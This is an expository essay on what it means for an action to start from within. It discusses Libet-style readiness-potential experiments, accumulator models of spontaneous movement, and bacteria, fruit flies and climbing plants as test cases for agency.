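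Schüür and Haggard agree that some self-generated actions are not merely operant, but they think the second definition has a problem. If nothing specifies an action, we have to suppose that some inner self produced it, and then we can ask what made that self produce it. We may feel that an inner self starts our actions, but they doubt that such feelings are reliable.

Their alternative, as Slors explains it, is that a self-generated action results from combining many kinds of input. A woman deciding whether to take a job might consider the salary, her last boss, her daughter's school and a bad feeling about the interviewer. Most of these inputs come from outside her, and she may not be aware of them all, but she can still correctly say that the decision was hers. Slors adds that people combine the same inputs differently, depending on their characters and histories, and that this is how the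 self contributes to the action.

An action may not have to be distinctive to be someone's own. Slors mentions travellers who study a timetable and all choose the same train. He says they initiate their actions in one sense, but not in a richer sense that involves what is particular to each person. The richer sense seems to be about self-expression. A traveller who catches the only train that will get her to work on time expresses little of her personality, but she still catches the train herself.

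*The troublesome distinction between self-generated and externally triggered action* (Obhi, 2012) is a commentary on Schüür and Haggard that drew a reply. Obhi had earlier worked with Haggard on a study whose title describes the two kinds of action as "physically distinct and independently controlled". The distinction can be both troublesome and physically real, because two movements can differ in how the brain produces them even if it is hard to say what makes one of them self-generated.

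Combining inputs also takes time, and people often seem to respond to a signal without combining anything. Slors gives the example of a driver who decided, after an expensive fine, always to stop at yellow lights, and who now brakes at them automatically. In Dretske's terms, the light triggers his braking, but his decision is a structuring cause, because it is why the light now makes him brake. Slors argues that the braking can be self-initiated even though the driver no longer thinks about it.

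This explains why responses to similar cues can differ so much. If a hypnotist had made a man open a window whenever he heard a bell, we would hesitate to call the action self-initiated, because the hypnotist set up the response. Slors accepts that coercion and manipulation undermine self-initiation, though he does not try to say exactly where the line falls. But on his account, the problem is how the man came to respond this way, and the bell itself is no more of a problem than a yellow light.

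### The driver at the broken traffic light

Bonicalzi and Haggard propose that actions come from within to different degrees. They imagine Mary driving home. In one case she stops at a traffic light and moves off when it turns green. In the other the light is broken, so she has to work out when to go. She has the same goal and presses the same pedal in both cases. But when the light is broken, she has to produce most of the information she needs, which the green light would otherwise give her. They call what the agent contributes autonomy, and place actions on a scale from reflexes to fully voluntary behaviour, with Aristotle's mixed actions somewhere in between.

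This is better than asking whether there was a cue, and it shows how misleading the word "internal" can be. At the broken light, Mary watches for pedestrians, looks at the other cars and moves into a gap in the traffic. The gap is itself an external cue, and she probably pays attention to more things outside her than she did at the working light. Her contribution is greater because she has to put more information together, though nearly all of it may come from outside her.

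Bonicalzi and Haggard do not measure this contribution, but information theory suggests a simple way to do it. If the signal leaves n equally likely moments at which the car might move off, then:

information still needed = log₂ n bits

At the working light, Mary has only one such moment, so she supplies log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the broken light leaves her eight suitable gaps and she is equally likely to choose any of them, she supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

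Suppose a third driver has a muscle spasm that is equally likely to push her foot onto the pedal at any of eight moments. Her movement also supplies 3 bits of information, but she has not done anything. Bonicalzi and Haggard could reply that the agent must generate the information herself and use it to pursue her goal. That is surely right, but then the amount of information is not what makes the movement an action. We have to know that the agent is acting before we can ask how much of the information the cue supplied.

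An action can also be fully intentional when the agent supplies almost no information. At a wedding, the registrar tells the bride what to say and pauses for her to say it. Her words and their timing are entirely predictable, but they may still be highly deliberate, since she means them and could have refused to say them.

Bonicalzi and Haggard can accept this example, because autonomy is only one part of their account. They also require control and flexibility, and they distinguish intentional actions from merely voluntary ones by whether the agent is conscious of what she is doing. A driver can move off at a green light while thinking about dinner, but she can hardly cross a busy junction that way. This may be why Mary seems to act more intentionally at the broken light, where she has to pay attention, than at the working light, where she can choose whether to.

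So when an agent has to supply more of the information herself, her action is more demanding and often leaves her more to decide, but that alone does not make it more intentional. It can affect how much credit she gets for the result. If Mary gets safely across the junction when the light is broken, her judgement deserves more of the credit than if she had followed the signal. But she still acts when she moves off at a green light, and she would stay where she was if a child ran into the road.

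## Whether actions start with a trigger or build up gradually

Anyone who says that a movement was triggered from inside assumes that a discrete event started it. A starting gun is such an event, but it is less clear that anything similar happens when a woman gets up from her armchair unprompted. If her movement grew gradually out of activity that was going on in her brain anyway, there may be no starting event, inside her or outside. Most of the evidence on this comes from one simple experiment and the long argument about what it measured.

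### Libet's clock

In 1965, Kornhuber and Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity over the brain's motor areas that can begin a second or more before a person makes a self-paced movement. *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) compared the start of this build-up with the moment people first feel they want to move.

Each participant watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. She waited for one full turn and then flexed her fingers or wrist whenever she felt like it. Electrodes on her scalp recorded the readiness potential, and electrodes on her forearm showed when the muscle activated. Afterwards she reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. Noise hides the readiness potential in any single recording, so the researchers averaged the recordings from 40 movements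 at a time.

In most sessions they asked participants to let the urge come by itself, without planning. In some series people nevertheless said that they had planned a few of the movements, and in those series the readiness potential began earlier. These are the approximate times before the muscle became active, based on the figures in the original study and in Lavazza (2016), *Free Will and Neuroscience*:

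| Series of movements | Readiness potential begins | Person reports the urge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | 550 ms | 200 ms | 350 ms |
| Some planning | 1,000 ms | 200 ms | 800 ms |

Libet and colleagues also checked how accurately people could use the clock by giving them faint pulses on the hand at unpredictable moments and asking when they had felt them. The average error was only about 50 ms. In other series, participants timed the movement itself instead of the urge. They gave later times for the movement, so they seemed able to tell wanting to move from moving. Three of the five students whose data the team used said they had occasionally surprised themselves by moving without noticing an urge first.

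Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin to initiate a free action before the person is aware of deciding to act. Libet (1999) wrote that the brain was "evidently beginning the volitional process" well before the muscle became active. On this reading, the action starts inside the person, but her conscious intention comes too late to start it and can at most veto it.

Recordings from single brain cells seem to support him. Lavazza describes a study by Fried and colleagues, who recorded from 1,019 neurons while 12 people moved a finger at will. From 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, they could predict the coming decision with over 80% accuracy 700 ms before the person reported making it. Early activity is evidently related to when people move. But this doesn't show that the movement has already begun, since we can also predict rain quite well from dark clouds before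 it starts.

### A wandering level and a threshold

*An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) proposes an explanation of the readiness potential that involves no early decision. In a standard account of how people judge what they see, such as which way dots are drifting, the brain adds up evidence until the total reaches a threshold, and then the person responds. Libet's participants had no evidence about when to move, but Schurger and colleagues suggested that the brain still uses this mechanism, with its own background noise as the input.

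Let x be the level of activity in this mechanism. Over a short time dt, it changes by:

dx = (I − kx)dt + cξ√dt

Here I is a weak, steady push towards moving, present because the participant knows she is supposed to move at some point in the trial. The leak, k, drains activity faster as activity builds up. The last term is noise, where ξ is a new random number drawn from a bell curve at each step and c sets the size of its effect. The person moves shortly after x first reaches the threshold.

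Schurger and colleagues fixed c at 0.1 and chose the other values to match how long people waited before moving. They got I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, the level would rise until the push and the leak balanced:

I − kx = 0, so x = I/k = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22

Without noise, the level would rise from zero to 0.19 after four seconds and 0.216 after eight, but it would never reach the threshold of 0.298, so the person would never move. With noise, the level fluctuates around 0.22 with a standard deviation of c/√(2k), or 0.1. The threshold is only 0.078 above that average, so a random rise will probably take the level over it soon. The push makes the person likely to move within the next several seconds, and the noise determines exactly when.

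It may seem odd that random noise could produce a smooth ramp. Suppose we took every occasion on which a river burst its banks and averaged its level over the week before. The average would climb steadily towards the flood even if the rain fell at random, because a river does not go from low to overflowing in a moment. Nor does x, since most of its value at one instant carries over to the next. If we ignore the fact that x cannot have reached the threshold earlier, its average value s seconds before the crossing is:

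0.22 + 0.078 exp(−0.5s)

This gives 0.231 four seconds before the crossing, 0.249 at two seconds, 0.267 at one second and 0.298 at the crossing. Accounting for the earlier restriction makes the last part of the curve steeper. In any one trial, x moves up and down erratically, but averaging largely cancels these movements out and leaves what the trials have in common, which is that they all end at the threshold. Researchers who work backwards from movements also leave out the upswings that came close to the threshold and fell back.

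Schurger and colleagues simulated many trials with the values they had chosen from the waiting times. The averaged curve closely matched the early part of the readiness potential they had measured (r² = 0.96), although they had not adjusted the values to fit it. They suggest that the brain commits to moving only at the crossing, about 150 ms before the button press. Their participants reported feeling the urge 152 ms before the press on average, so if they are right, the long gap between decision and awareness mostly disappears.

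### Interrupting people with a click

If these fluctuations go on all the time, they should affect people who are not about to move. To test this, Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task but sometimes interrupted it with a click that told the participant to press the button immediately. Someone whose activity happened to be close to the threshold should respond faster than someone whose activity was low. Suppose the click raises x by 1 unit per second. Then x would reach the threshold in 28 ms from 0.27, but in 128 ms from 0.17.

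The researchers compared the fastest third of each person's responses with the slowest third. As they had predicted, the electrical signal in the half-second before the click was already more negative when the response would be fast, as it is in the readiness potential. Participants could not know when the click was coming, so this difference could not be preparation for it. They had to say "coincidence" if they were already about to press when the click came, which was rare, and the researchers excluded those trials. Fast responses also did not come mainly from late in the trial, when people might have been growing generally readier to move.

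The result is good evidence that slow fluctuations affect how quickly people can act. It is weaker evidence that these fluctuations explain the whole readiness potential, and Schurger and colleagues claim only to have shown that this is possible. Their model also leaves some things out. For example, it treats each trial as independent, but people who waited a long time on one trial tended to wait a long time on the next.

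The click also makes it harder to separate inner triggers from outer ones. It made people press, but when they pressed depended partly on their brain activity beforehand. How quickly a sprinter reacts to the gun may likewise depend partly on fluctuations in her brain activity before it fires.

### Noise that falls before people act

*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) reports signs that the brain does something special in the second or two before an uncued movement, which it would not need to do if the readiness potential were only selected noise. Participants could skip a long wait for some dots to drift, and their brain activity became less variable before they skipped. This drop was larger when they chose the moment themselves than when they skipped in response to a cross turning red, even though the red crosses were timed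 to match their own earlier skips.

Part of this fall in variability from trial to trial was an artefact of setting every recording to zero at the moment of the skip, but the researchers did this in both conditions. A general difference between the conditions, such as how hard people were concentrating, should also have appeared just before the dots drifted, but it did not.

An accumulator model already predicts some convergence, because every path has to reach the same threshold. To reproduce the difference between conditions, Khalighinejad and colleagues replaced the constant noise level c with one that could change steadily from c₁ to c₂ during the trial. In the best fits, the noise fell by 0.03 on average for self-initiated skips and rose by 0.02 for cued ones. The push and the leak also differed between conditions, but less. The revised model predicted fairly well which participants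 would show the largest difference in variability (r = 0.90). Activity also became less variable within single trials before self-initiated skips, as the model implied.

The equation has no separate term for the red cross, which appeared about 0.7 seconds before the average cued skip, so its exact values may be off because they partly reflect the cross's effect. But the fall in variability before self-initiated skips appeared in the recordings themselves and doesn't depend on the equation.

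Khalighinejad and colleagues think this extra process brings the accumulator closer to the older view that consistent preparation leads up to the movement. They leave open whether the process causes the decision to act or results from it. Because they worked backwards from skips, they could not see directly whether the process often occurs without a skip. They doubt it, since they found no clear sign of unfinished versions of the process in the brain rhythms that change before movement.

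Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, made a different change to the noise, studying an accumulator whose input also drifts slowly. The 2012 equation uses fresh noise at every step, but real neural noise at one moment resembles the noise just before it. Even researchers who accept the threshold are still working out how much of the slow build-up comes from accumulation and how much was already in the noise.

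### When an intention begins

Libet's argument also depends on when the intention began, and estimates of that time vary a great deal with the method. In *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act*, Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2016) used two methods with the same 12 people. With a Libet clock, participants put the start of their intention an average of 0.145 seconds before the button press. In the other task, they looked at landscape photographs and pressed a button when they wanted the next one. When they heard an occasional beep, they had to hold back if they were intending to press at that moment and otherwise ignore the beep.

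The second method is based on the idea that a beep will stop a press only if the intention to press has already begun. If intentions begin two seconds ahead, people should rarely press within two seconds of a beep, except when the beep comes too late for them to stop. By this measure, the intention began 2.17 seconds before the press, and people could no longer stop once the press was about a quarter of a second away. The readiness potential in the same task began about 1.5 seconds before the press. On average, then, the intention came before the readiness potential, which is the opposite of what Libet found.

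Verbaarschot and colleagues think the two methods detect different stages of one process, in which a person has some awareness of being about to act well before she can report it without a prompt. A sceptic could say instead that the beep made people count a vague plan to press soon as an intention to press now.

More recent work gives further reason to distrust a single figure. In *Decoding time from space* (2026), Han, Steinborn and Cao review more than a century of experiments with clocks like Libet's. People tend to remember a moving pointer as further along than it was, and a key press can last more than 200 ms, so two people may time different parts of it. Events after a movement can also change the time people report for their intention. Lavazza describes an experiment in which people pressed a button and heard a tone up to 60 ms later. The later the tone, the later they thought they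 had intended to press.

Han and colleagues also make the more basic criticism that participants using the clock have to place every mental event at a position in a single sequence. Someone who gradually came to want to move still has to point to one place on the dial, so participants' reports are no evidence that their intentions began at a particular moment.

*Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action* (Shum, Galang and Brass, 2025) uses a version of the accumulator with two thresholds. The participant first forms a conditional intention from the instructions, and this intention sets the thresholds and how fast activity builds up. When activity crosses the first threshold, she becomes aware of intending to move. If it then crosses the second, she can no longer stop. If it falls back before reaching the second, she does not move, and it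 will seem to her that she changed her mind.

It is unclear what the brain accumulates when it has no evidence to go on. One suggestion is that it uses signals from the body. Shum and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues, who found that people in Libet's task were more likely to press while breathing out, but not when they were responding to something they saw. To test signals from the hand, Shum and colleagues had 78 people put a hand and forearm in water at 10°C for 20 seconds and then do Libet's task. They expected that numbness in the hand that pressed the key would delay both the intention and the press, but the cooling affected neither. The cooling was mild, and other bodily signals could still matter, but the "noise" in these models remains largely unidentified.

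### Three answers to where the start is

One answer is that an uncued action starts when brain activity crosses the threshold, which gives the action a trigger inside the agent. Schurger and colleagues compare the crossing to tipping over the first in a row of dominoes, though removing a later domino could still stop the row. They connect it with a sudden increase in the excitability of the motor cortex about 100 ms before the muscle contracts, so the threshold may correspond to something fairly abrupt in the brain. But the fluctuation that crosses the threshold is much like the ones that didn't reach it, so the crossing does little to explain why the person moved.

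One could instead say, as Libet did, that the action starts when the build-up does. The fall in variability that Khalighinejad and colleagues found gives this answer some support, as does *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation*, a brain-imaging study that found activity rising several seconds before movement in sensory, association and motor regions. But a gradual build-up has no obvious first moment. In the series with some planning, Libet and colleagues found a gap of 800 ms or 500 ms between the readiness potential and the urge, depending on how they defined the start of the potential. Verbaarschot and colleagues looked back from the press for the point at which a few successive readings all differed from the baseline, or at which a computer could tell the signal from the baseline. Other sensible rules would give other times. And if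 similar build-ups often fade away, it would be strange to count each one as the start of an action.

The remaining answer is that an action has no single start. A dinner party might begin when the first guest rings the bell, when everyone has a drink or when they sit down to eat. None of these is the real beginning, though the party has certainly begun by the main course. Similarly, a person may agree to move at some time, then become readier to move, notice an urge, pass the point where she could stop, and finally tense a muscle. This currently seems the best description of uncued movements, since different methods reliably give different starting points.

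The gradual build-up account does not refute the spontaneity requirement, since a movement with no trigger has no external trigger. But defenders of the requirement can no longer say that such movements are special because they have an internal trigger while the sprinter's has an external one.

### Whether noise can time an agent's own action

Even if there is a threshold crossing, it may not be the agent's doing if noise determines when it happens. Van Inwagen's chance objection to agent-causal theories applies here too. If random fluctuations made someone move now rather than half a second later, she does not seem to have settled the timing herself.

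The work of Schurger and colleagues suggests a reply. A man reading a newspaper puts a cup of coffee within reach because he means to drink it. Sooner or later he will reach for it, and a fluctuation may determine exactly when. He reaches because he wants coffee, and the fluctuation explains only why he reaches at that moment. In Dretske's terms, his intention is a structuring cause and the fluctuation is a triggering cause.

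In the model, the push I represents the participant's aim of moving at some point. If crossing the threshold had no effect, x would spend about 22% of its time above it with the push. Without the push, x's average would drop from 0.22 to zero, and x would be above the threshold only about 0.1% of the time. So the same noise that soon makes a willing participant move would hardly ever move someone who didn't intend to.

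An intention can, however, set up conditions that make a movement likely without making the movement intentional. The nervous climber's wish made his hands likely to slip, but he did not let go intentionally. The newspaper reader, unlike the climber, remains in control. If he remembers that the coffee is scalding, he will stop being disposed to reach for it, and a fluctuation that would have sent his hand towards the cup will no longer do so. The climber could not have steadied his nerves just by changing his mind.

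With this addition, the reply works well when the agent doesn't care about the exact moment. She may even intend to leave a detail to chance, as when a teacher draws names from a hat to decide who reads first. Schurger and colleagues suggest that fluctuations might also tip someone who is both hungry and thirsty towards a muffin rather than a coffee. That seems harmless if he would have been happy with either. It would be more troubling if noise determined whether a woman accepted a job, because she presumably wants to base that decision on her reasons. The experiments give no evidence that noise settles such choices, since they deliberately removed any reason to prefer one moment to another.

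### Launching an action and staying with it

Libet asked whether a conscious intention starts a movement. An intention that arrives too late to start a movement could still play a part in it, because an intention can persist through a movement, as Searle's intention-in-action does. Bonicalzi and Haggard conclude from their discussion of Libet that intentions can play an active part in action without being tied to its initiation.

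The accumulator fits this idea surprisingly well. The only term in the equation that represents the person's purpose is the push, which is constant throughout the trial. No term corresponds to an intention that appears just before the movement and sets it off. Her purpose acts on the mechanism the whole time she waits, much as a driver's wish to get home affects her readiness to pull out long before a gap appears in the traffic.

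The model covers events only up to the crossing, so it doesn't describe what a persisting intention does once the movement is under way. The philosopher Yair Levy holds that intentional actions are bodily movements that we can continue or stop at will. For example, a woman raising her hand to ask a question can lower it again, but she cannot stop herself from gasping. Bonicalzi and Haggard object that this does not explain where her control comes from. A persisting intention could be part of the explanation, because she keeps her hand up while she still wants to ask the question and lowers it when someone else asks it first.

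Whether a fluctuation determines when an action starts matters less if the action lasts longer. When a waiter carries a full tray across a crowded room, it hardly matters whether a fluctuation determined when he set off, because his intention keeps him heading for the right table and makes him wait when a child runs past. A flick of the wrist is over almost as soon as it starts, and it may be too late to stop it in the last quarter of a second before it begins. A persisting intention can affect such a movement mainly by making the person ready for it and leaving her free to call it off before that point.

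## Bacteria, flies and plants as test cases

In the accumulator model, noise helps determine when a person moves, but she moves because she intends to. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* also changes course at moments that depend largely on chance, but it has no intentions, and its surroundings determine which way it ends up going. Fruit flies and climbing plants also move without an obvious cue, so all three can help show what an internal start contributes to an action.

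### Runs and tumbles

An *E. coli* cell is about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims with several thin filaments, each turned by a motor at its base. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line, which biologists call a run. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell tumbles on the spot, then sets off in a new, largely random direction.

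In 1972, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked single cells under a microscope. Runs lasted about a second on average, and tumbles about a tenth of a second. The cells alternated between the two even in a uniform liquid, so no change in their surroundings was prompting them. Chance molecular events inside a cell are enough to make its motors switch.

A chemical gradient changes how often the cell tumbles. The cell compares the concentration of a chemical, such as an amino acid, over the last second or so with the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so runs towards the source last longer than runs away from it. The gradient has little effect on the direction the cell takes after each tumble. This way of moving up or down a gradient is called chemotaxis.

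A simple example shows how this makes the cell drift towards food. Suppose a cell in a narrow channel can swim only up or down the gradient, at a speed v of 20 micrometres per second, and is equally likely to go either way after a tumble. If runs last 1.5 seconds on average going up and 1 second going down, and tumbles last 0.1 seconds, then:

drift = v(T_up − T_down) / (T_up + T_down + 2T_tumble) = 20 × 0.5 / 2.7 ≈ 3.7 micrometres per second

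In a minute the cell gets about 220 micrometres closer to the food, more than a hundred times its own length, although it spends 40% of its running time swimming away from it. In open water it would drift more slowly, because many runs would take it sideways. If runs lasted equally long in both directions, the drift would be zero.

A bacterium's tumble in a uniform liquid meets the spontaneity requirement, but it isn't directed at anything. Its drift up a gradient looks much more like pursuing a goal. The drift is persistent and plastic in Nagel's sense, since a cell pushed back by a current tends to drift up again from wherever it is. But the cell drifts in this direction only because something outside it affects when it tumbles.

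*E. coli* also makes it harder to separate initiation from guidance. The cell cannot steer during a run, so it guides its journey by changing when it starts the next tumble. Someone who thinks guidance matters and initiation does not can still say the whole journey is guided, but that guidance consists of timing a series of starts.

### Whether a bacterium weighs its goals

Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium swimming towards food as an agent, partly because it meets their condition of interactional asymmetry. Ball adds that biologists cannot fully predict chemotaxis from the stimuli alone, and that a bacterium's behaviour also depends on its internal state. But unpredictability gives little support to the claim that bacteria are agents, since no one can predict when a radium atom will decay either.

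The philosopher Hugh Desmond, in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, doubts that pursuing a goal is enough to make something an agent. A robot lawnmower pursues a goal, but its designer decided in advance how it would respond to each obstacle. Natural selection may likewise have fixed how a bacterium responds to each chemical. If so, Desmond thinks selection explains the behaviour and we gain nothing by calling the bacterium an agent.

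Desmond proposes that an organism acts as an agent when it has several conflicting goals and natural selection has not fixed which takes priority. His example is a gazelle that is grazing as a lion approaches. Eating and escaping both matter to the gazelle, but it can't do both. How close it lets the lion come may depend on how hungry it is, how fast it can run, whether it has young nearby and how far away the next water hole is. Desmond compares the gazelle to a judge who weighs the details of a case before passing sentence. A judge who merely applied a formula would be calculating, and whoever wrote the formula would have made the real decision.

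*E. coli* has competing attractions. Aspartate, serine and several sugars attract it, while leucine and some metal ions repel it. It detects these chemicals with different kinds of receptor, which sit together in clusters and affect one another's signals. How strongly a chemical attracts the cell is only loosely related to how much it helps the cell grow, so chemotaxis is probably not just a way of finding the best food.

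Desmond reports that bacteria pause when their signals conflict, and takes this as a sign that their goals are evenly balanced. This is weak evidence that bacteria weigh goals, because the research he cites is about pauses in the flagellar motor, which can stop briefly for mechanical reasons. He doesn't claim to have shown that *E. coli* is an agent. He says biologists would have to show that individual cells resolve such conflicts in ways that depend on their particular circumstances and that natural selection did not fix in advance.

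Even a response to a new situation might not show that the cell is judging. Suppose the receptors simply add up their signals and the cell tumbles less when the total rises. The cell could then respond to a mixture of chemicals that none of its ancestors ever met, but it would be judging no more than a calculator does when it adds numbers nobody has added before, because an existing rule already covers the new case. Desmond would have to show that there is no such rule, which is much harder than showing that the situation is new.

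His model also reverses the spontaneity requirement. He thinks some input from the environment always decides which way a deliberating organism goes, and that a choice without decisive input would be just noise. On this view, the unprompted tumble is the least promising candidate for agency among the bacterium's behaviors.

### Flies in a white drum

Fruit flies provide a more complicated example of unprompted movement. For *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Maye, Hsieh and colleagues glued flies to small copper hooks and let them fly in place for half an hour inside an evenly lit white drum. A meter measured each fly's attempts to turn. Free-flying flies change direction in quick, sharp turns, and the tethered flies kept trying to make similar turns even though they had nothing to look at.

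One group of 13 flies was tested in the white drum. Another 13 could turn a drum with a single black stripe by trying to turn themselves, and a third group of 13 could do the same with an evenly patterned drum. The researchers recorded the time between turns and asked whether random noise could have produced these intervals.

If flies turned at random but at a steady average rate, long intervals between turns would be very rare. With an average of one turn a second, intervals longer than ten seconds would be about 8,100 times rarer than intervals longer than one second. In the patterned drum, the flies' intervals were closer to a distribution in which the longer intervals are only ten times rarer. Flies in the white drum also had far more long intervals than a steady random process would produce.

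A random process whose rate varies at random can also produce long gaps between turns. To test for this, Maye and colleagues shuffled the order of each fly's gaps. Shuffling kept the number of long and short gaps the same but destroyed a pattern in their order, which means that when a fly turned depended partly on when it had turned before. They then tried to forecast the rest of each recording from part of it. Nonlinear models, in which small differences can grow into large ones, did better than linear models. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* later applied different measures to the experiment and also described the flies' behaviour as low in randomness.

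Maye and colleagues conclude that an "initiator" in the fly's brain generates turns without needing a cue. They think the initiator may well be deterministic, though it would still be very hard to predict because, like the weather, it is unstable. The experiment therefore suggests that flies don't simply respond to stimuli, but it doesn't support Steward's view that an animal's movements must be open until it makes them.

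The flies' situation may still have caused them to turn. The researchers suppose that the flies were strongly motivated to escape, which is plausible because they were glued to hooks. Being stuck could explain why a fly kept turning, but not why it turned at a particular moment. Similarly, Libet's participants moved because the experimenter asked them to, but the request didn't explain when they moved.

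### What spontaneous turning is for

Brembs (2010), in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, argues that animals benefit from being hard to predict. The tentacled snake hunts fish that dart away from any sudden disturbance in the water. It moves part of its body on one side of a fish, and the fish darts straight into its mouth. A cockroach also runs away from a puff of air, but the exact angle varies so much that a predator can't tell where the cockroach will go.

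The cockroach is almost the opposite of *E. coli*. An external cue sets off its escape, but something inside it largely determines the exact direction. The cockroach clearly runs to get away from danger, whereas a tumble by *E. coli* in a uniform liquid has no such aim. If we had to say which of the two was acting, most of us would choose the cockroach, despite the external trigger.

Brembs regards variable behaviour as a trait that brains control, and free will as a matter of degree, somewhere between pure chance and complete determination. Martin Heisenberg, another neurobiologist who works on flies, argued in a 2009 *Nature* essay that an action can be free without being conscious, provided that the animal generates it itself. He treated the random tumbling of *E. coli* as action rather than reaction because it doesn't depend on an outside stimulus, whereas Desmond would call it noise.

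Heisenberg is right that the tumble is not a reaction to a stimulus, but that seems a poor reason to call it free, since the same is true of a muscle spasm. Brembs has a better argument, which is that animals can control how much their behaviour varies. In one experiment, a beam of heat came on whenever a tethered fly began to turn left and went off when it turned right. The fly turned both ways equally often before training but had largely stopped turning left afterwards, whereas a spasm would not adjust to its effects in this way.

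It is less clear that an untrained fly's turns are directed at anything. Maye and colleagues suggest that the turns are part of a search, because mixing many short flights with a few long ones is an efficient way to look for scarce, randomly scattered things. *Free-Flight Odor Tracking in Drosophila* found that flies often make four or more turns in a row in the same direction, which takes them back over the same ground and makes them less likely to miss something nearby.

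Someone looking for her keys may lift a cushion at random, but she lifts it to find them and stops looking once she has them. A fly's turning could be a search of this kind, or it could be a pattern that helped the fly's ancestors find food and that the fly produces whether or not it is looking for any. We cannot tell which by watching the fly in the white drum, since the drum contains nothing to find. We would need to know whether the pattern changes when the fly has no use for what it would be searching for. Adams and Dickinson tested this in rats by making them dislike their food.

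Even if the fly's turns have no goal, the fly may need them to acquire one. The fly in the heat beam could learn to avoid turning left only because it sometimes turned left. Maye and colleagues suggest that animals find out which events they can control by trying different movements and noticing what changes. On this view, movements that start inside the animal come before goal-directed action in its development, but the goal depends on how those movements affect its surroundings.

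### Why shoots go round in circles

The tip of a growing shoot usually traces a slow circle, ellipse or spiral. Charles Darwin, who studied this movement in many species with his son Francis, named it circumnutation. Climbing plants make especially wide circles, which can bring them into contact with something to climb. Botanists distinguish these movements from tropisms, in which a plant bends towards or away from a stimulus such as light.

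Darwin thought that something inside the plant drove the circling. In 1967, Israelsson and Johnsson proposed instead that the shoot keeps overshooting as it corrects a lean. When a shoot leans, cells in it detect the pull of gravity and the lower side starts to grow faster. This response is delayed, so when the shoot is upright, the lower side is still growing fast enough to carry it past the vertical. It then leans the other way and the process repeats. If this happens in two directions at once, slightly out of step, the tip goes round in a circle.

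Late readings would make the cruise control swing in the same way. If x is the shoot's lean in one direction and the correction arrives after a delay τ, then:

dx/dt = −kx(t − τ)

The swings keep going when k times the delay τ reaches π/2, and each complete swing then takes 4τ, so a half-hour delay would produce a circle every two hours.

The two explanations predict different results in orbit, where a plant is almost weightless. If the circling comes entirely from overshooting, it should stop there. In 1983, Brown and Chapman sent sunflower seedlings up on the first Spacelab mission, and the seedlings kept circling. This was good evidence that the movement does not require gravity.

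In 2009, Johnsson and colleagues reported that thale cress stems on the International Space Station made only very small movements when weightless, but much larger ones when a centrifuge simulated gravity. On Earth, a mutant morning glory without normal gravity-sensing cells fails to circle or twine properly. The best explanation seems to be that plants have some internal rhythm that gravity greatly amplifies, though how much gravity contributes may differ between species.

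Even on the overshoot account, circumnutation has no external trigger, because gravity is constant and no outside event sets off each swing. The shoot responds to its own lean, which its previous response produced. A healthy shoot may circle for as long as it grows, so it would be hard to find a first movement that something could have triggered.

### Thick poles and thin poles

Researchers at the University of Padua have studied how pea plants approach a support by filming them with time-lapse cameras and tracking their tendrils in three dimensions. They review this work in *Motor cognition in plants* (Bonato, Castiello and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, each plant grew with a thin pole, a thick pole, a photograph of a pole or no support.

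Plants with a real pole changed the direction of their circling and moved towards it. Their tendrils moved faster and opened wider for the thin pole than for the thick one. This is surprising because people open their hands wider to grasp thicker objects. Plants with only a photograph kept circling as if nothing were there.

Other experiments found further differences:

- Plants made more small corrections near a thick pole than near a thin one, and took longer to reach it.
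- When there were two poles, plants tended to go for the thinner one. They also moved faster than plants with a single pole, and made fewer but larger circles.
- When the pole hung above the soil, out of reach of the roots, the plants could not find it or adjust their movements to its thickness.

Bonato and colleagues compare the first finding to the way people slow down when a task needs more precision. They think plants find thick poles harder to grasp, which fits Darwin's observation that some tendrils seize a thick stick and then let go of it. In their view, the plant plans its approach rather than merely reacting.

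The experiments show that a plant can respond to a pole before its tendrils touch it, but it is less clear that the plant plans anything. If the roots detect the pole, a thick one might alter the plant's growth in a way that also slows its tendrils, without the plant anticipating a difficult grasp. The corrections are better evidence that the movement has a goal, at least on Nagel's account. An older experiment with passion flowers provides similar evidence. The experimenter moved the support each time a tendril came near, and the tendril kept changing course to follow it. Like Hershberger's chicks, the tendril was evidently responding to where the target was, which does not require a plan.

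### Whether climbing plants meet Libet's criteria

Wang, Guerra and colleagues (2021), in *Sowing the seeds of intentionality*, go further and argue that climbing plants act intentionally. One of their arguments uses Libet's three criteria for a voluntary act, which they treat as criteria for an intentional one:

| Libet's criterion | How climbing plants are supposed to meet it |
|---|---|
| The act arises from within, without an external cue | They move and choose a support because of an "endogenous need to seek the sun" |
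| Nothing external compels it | Their circling comes from their own nature |
| The person feels that she is free to start or not | They can stop if a support is unsuitable or missing |

The first row is wrong because a need, which can last for the plant's whole life, is not a trigger. If an inner need were enough to meet Libet's criterion, the sprinter would meet it because she badly wants to win, and a person whose pupils shrink in bright light would meet it because her eyes need protection.

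A plant's circling may have no external cue, so it could meet the first criterion for a different reason. But Wang and colleagues' main evidence of intention is that plants change their movements in response to a support, which is external. So the movements that look most purposeful fit the criterion least well.

The second row is more plausible, because Libet mentioned only external compulsion. But it doesn't establish much, since a sneeze also comes from a person's own nature and she may be unable to prevent it.

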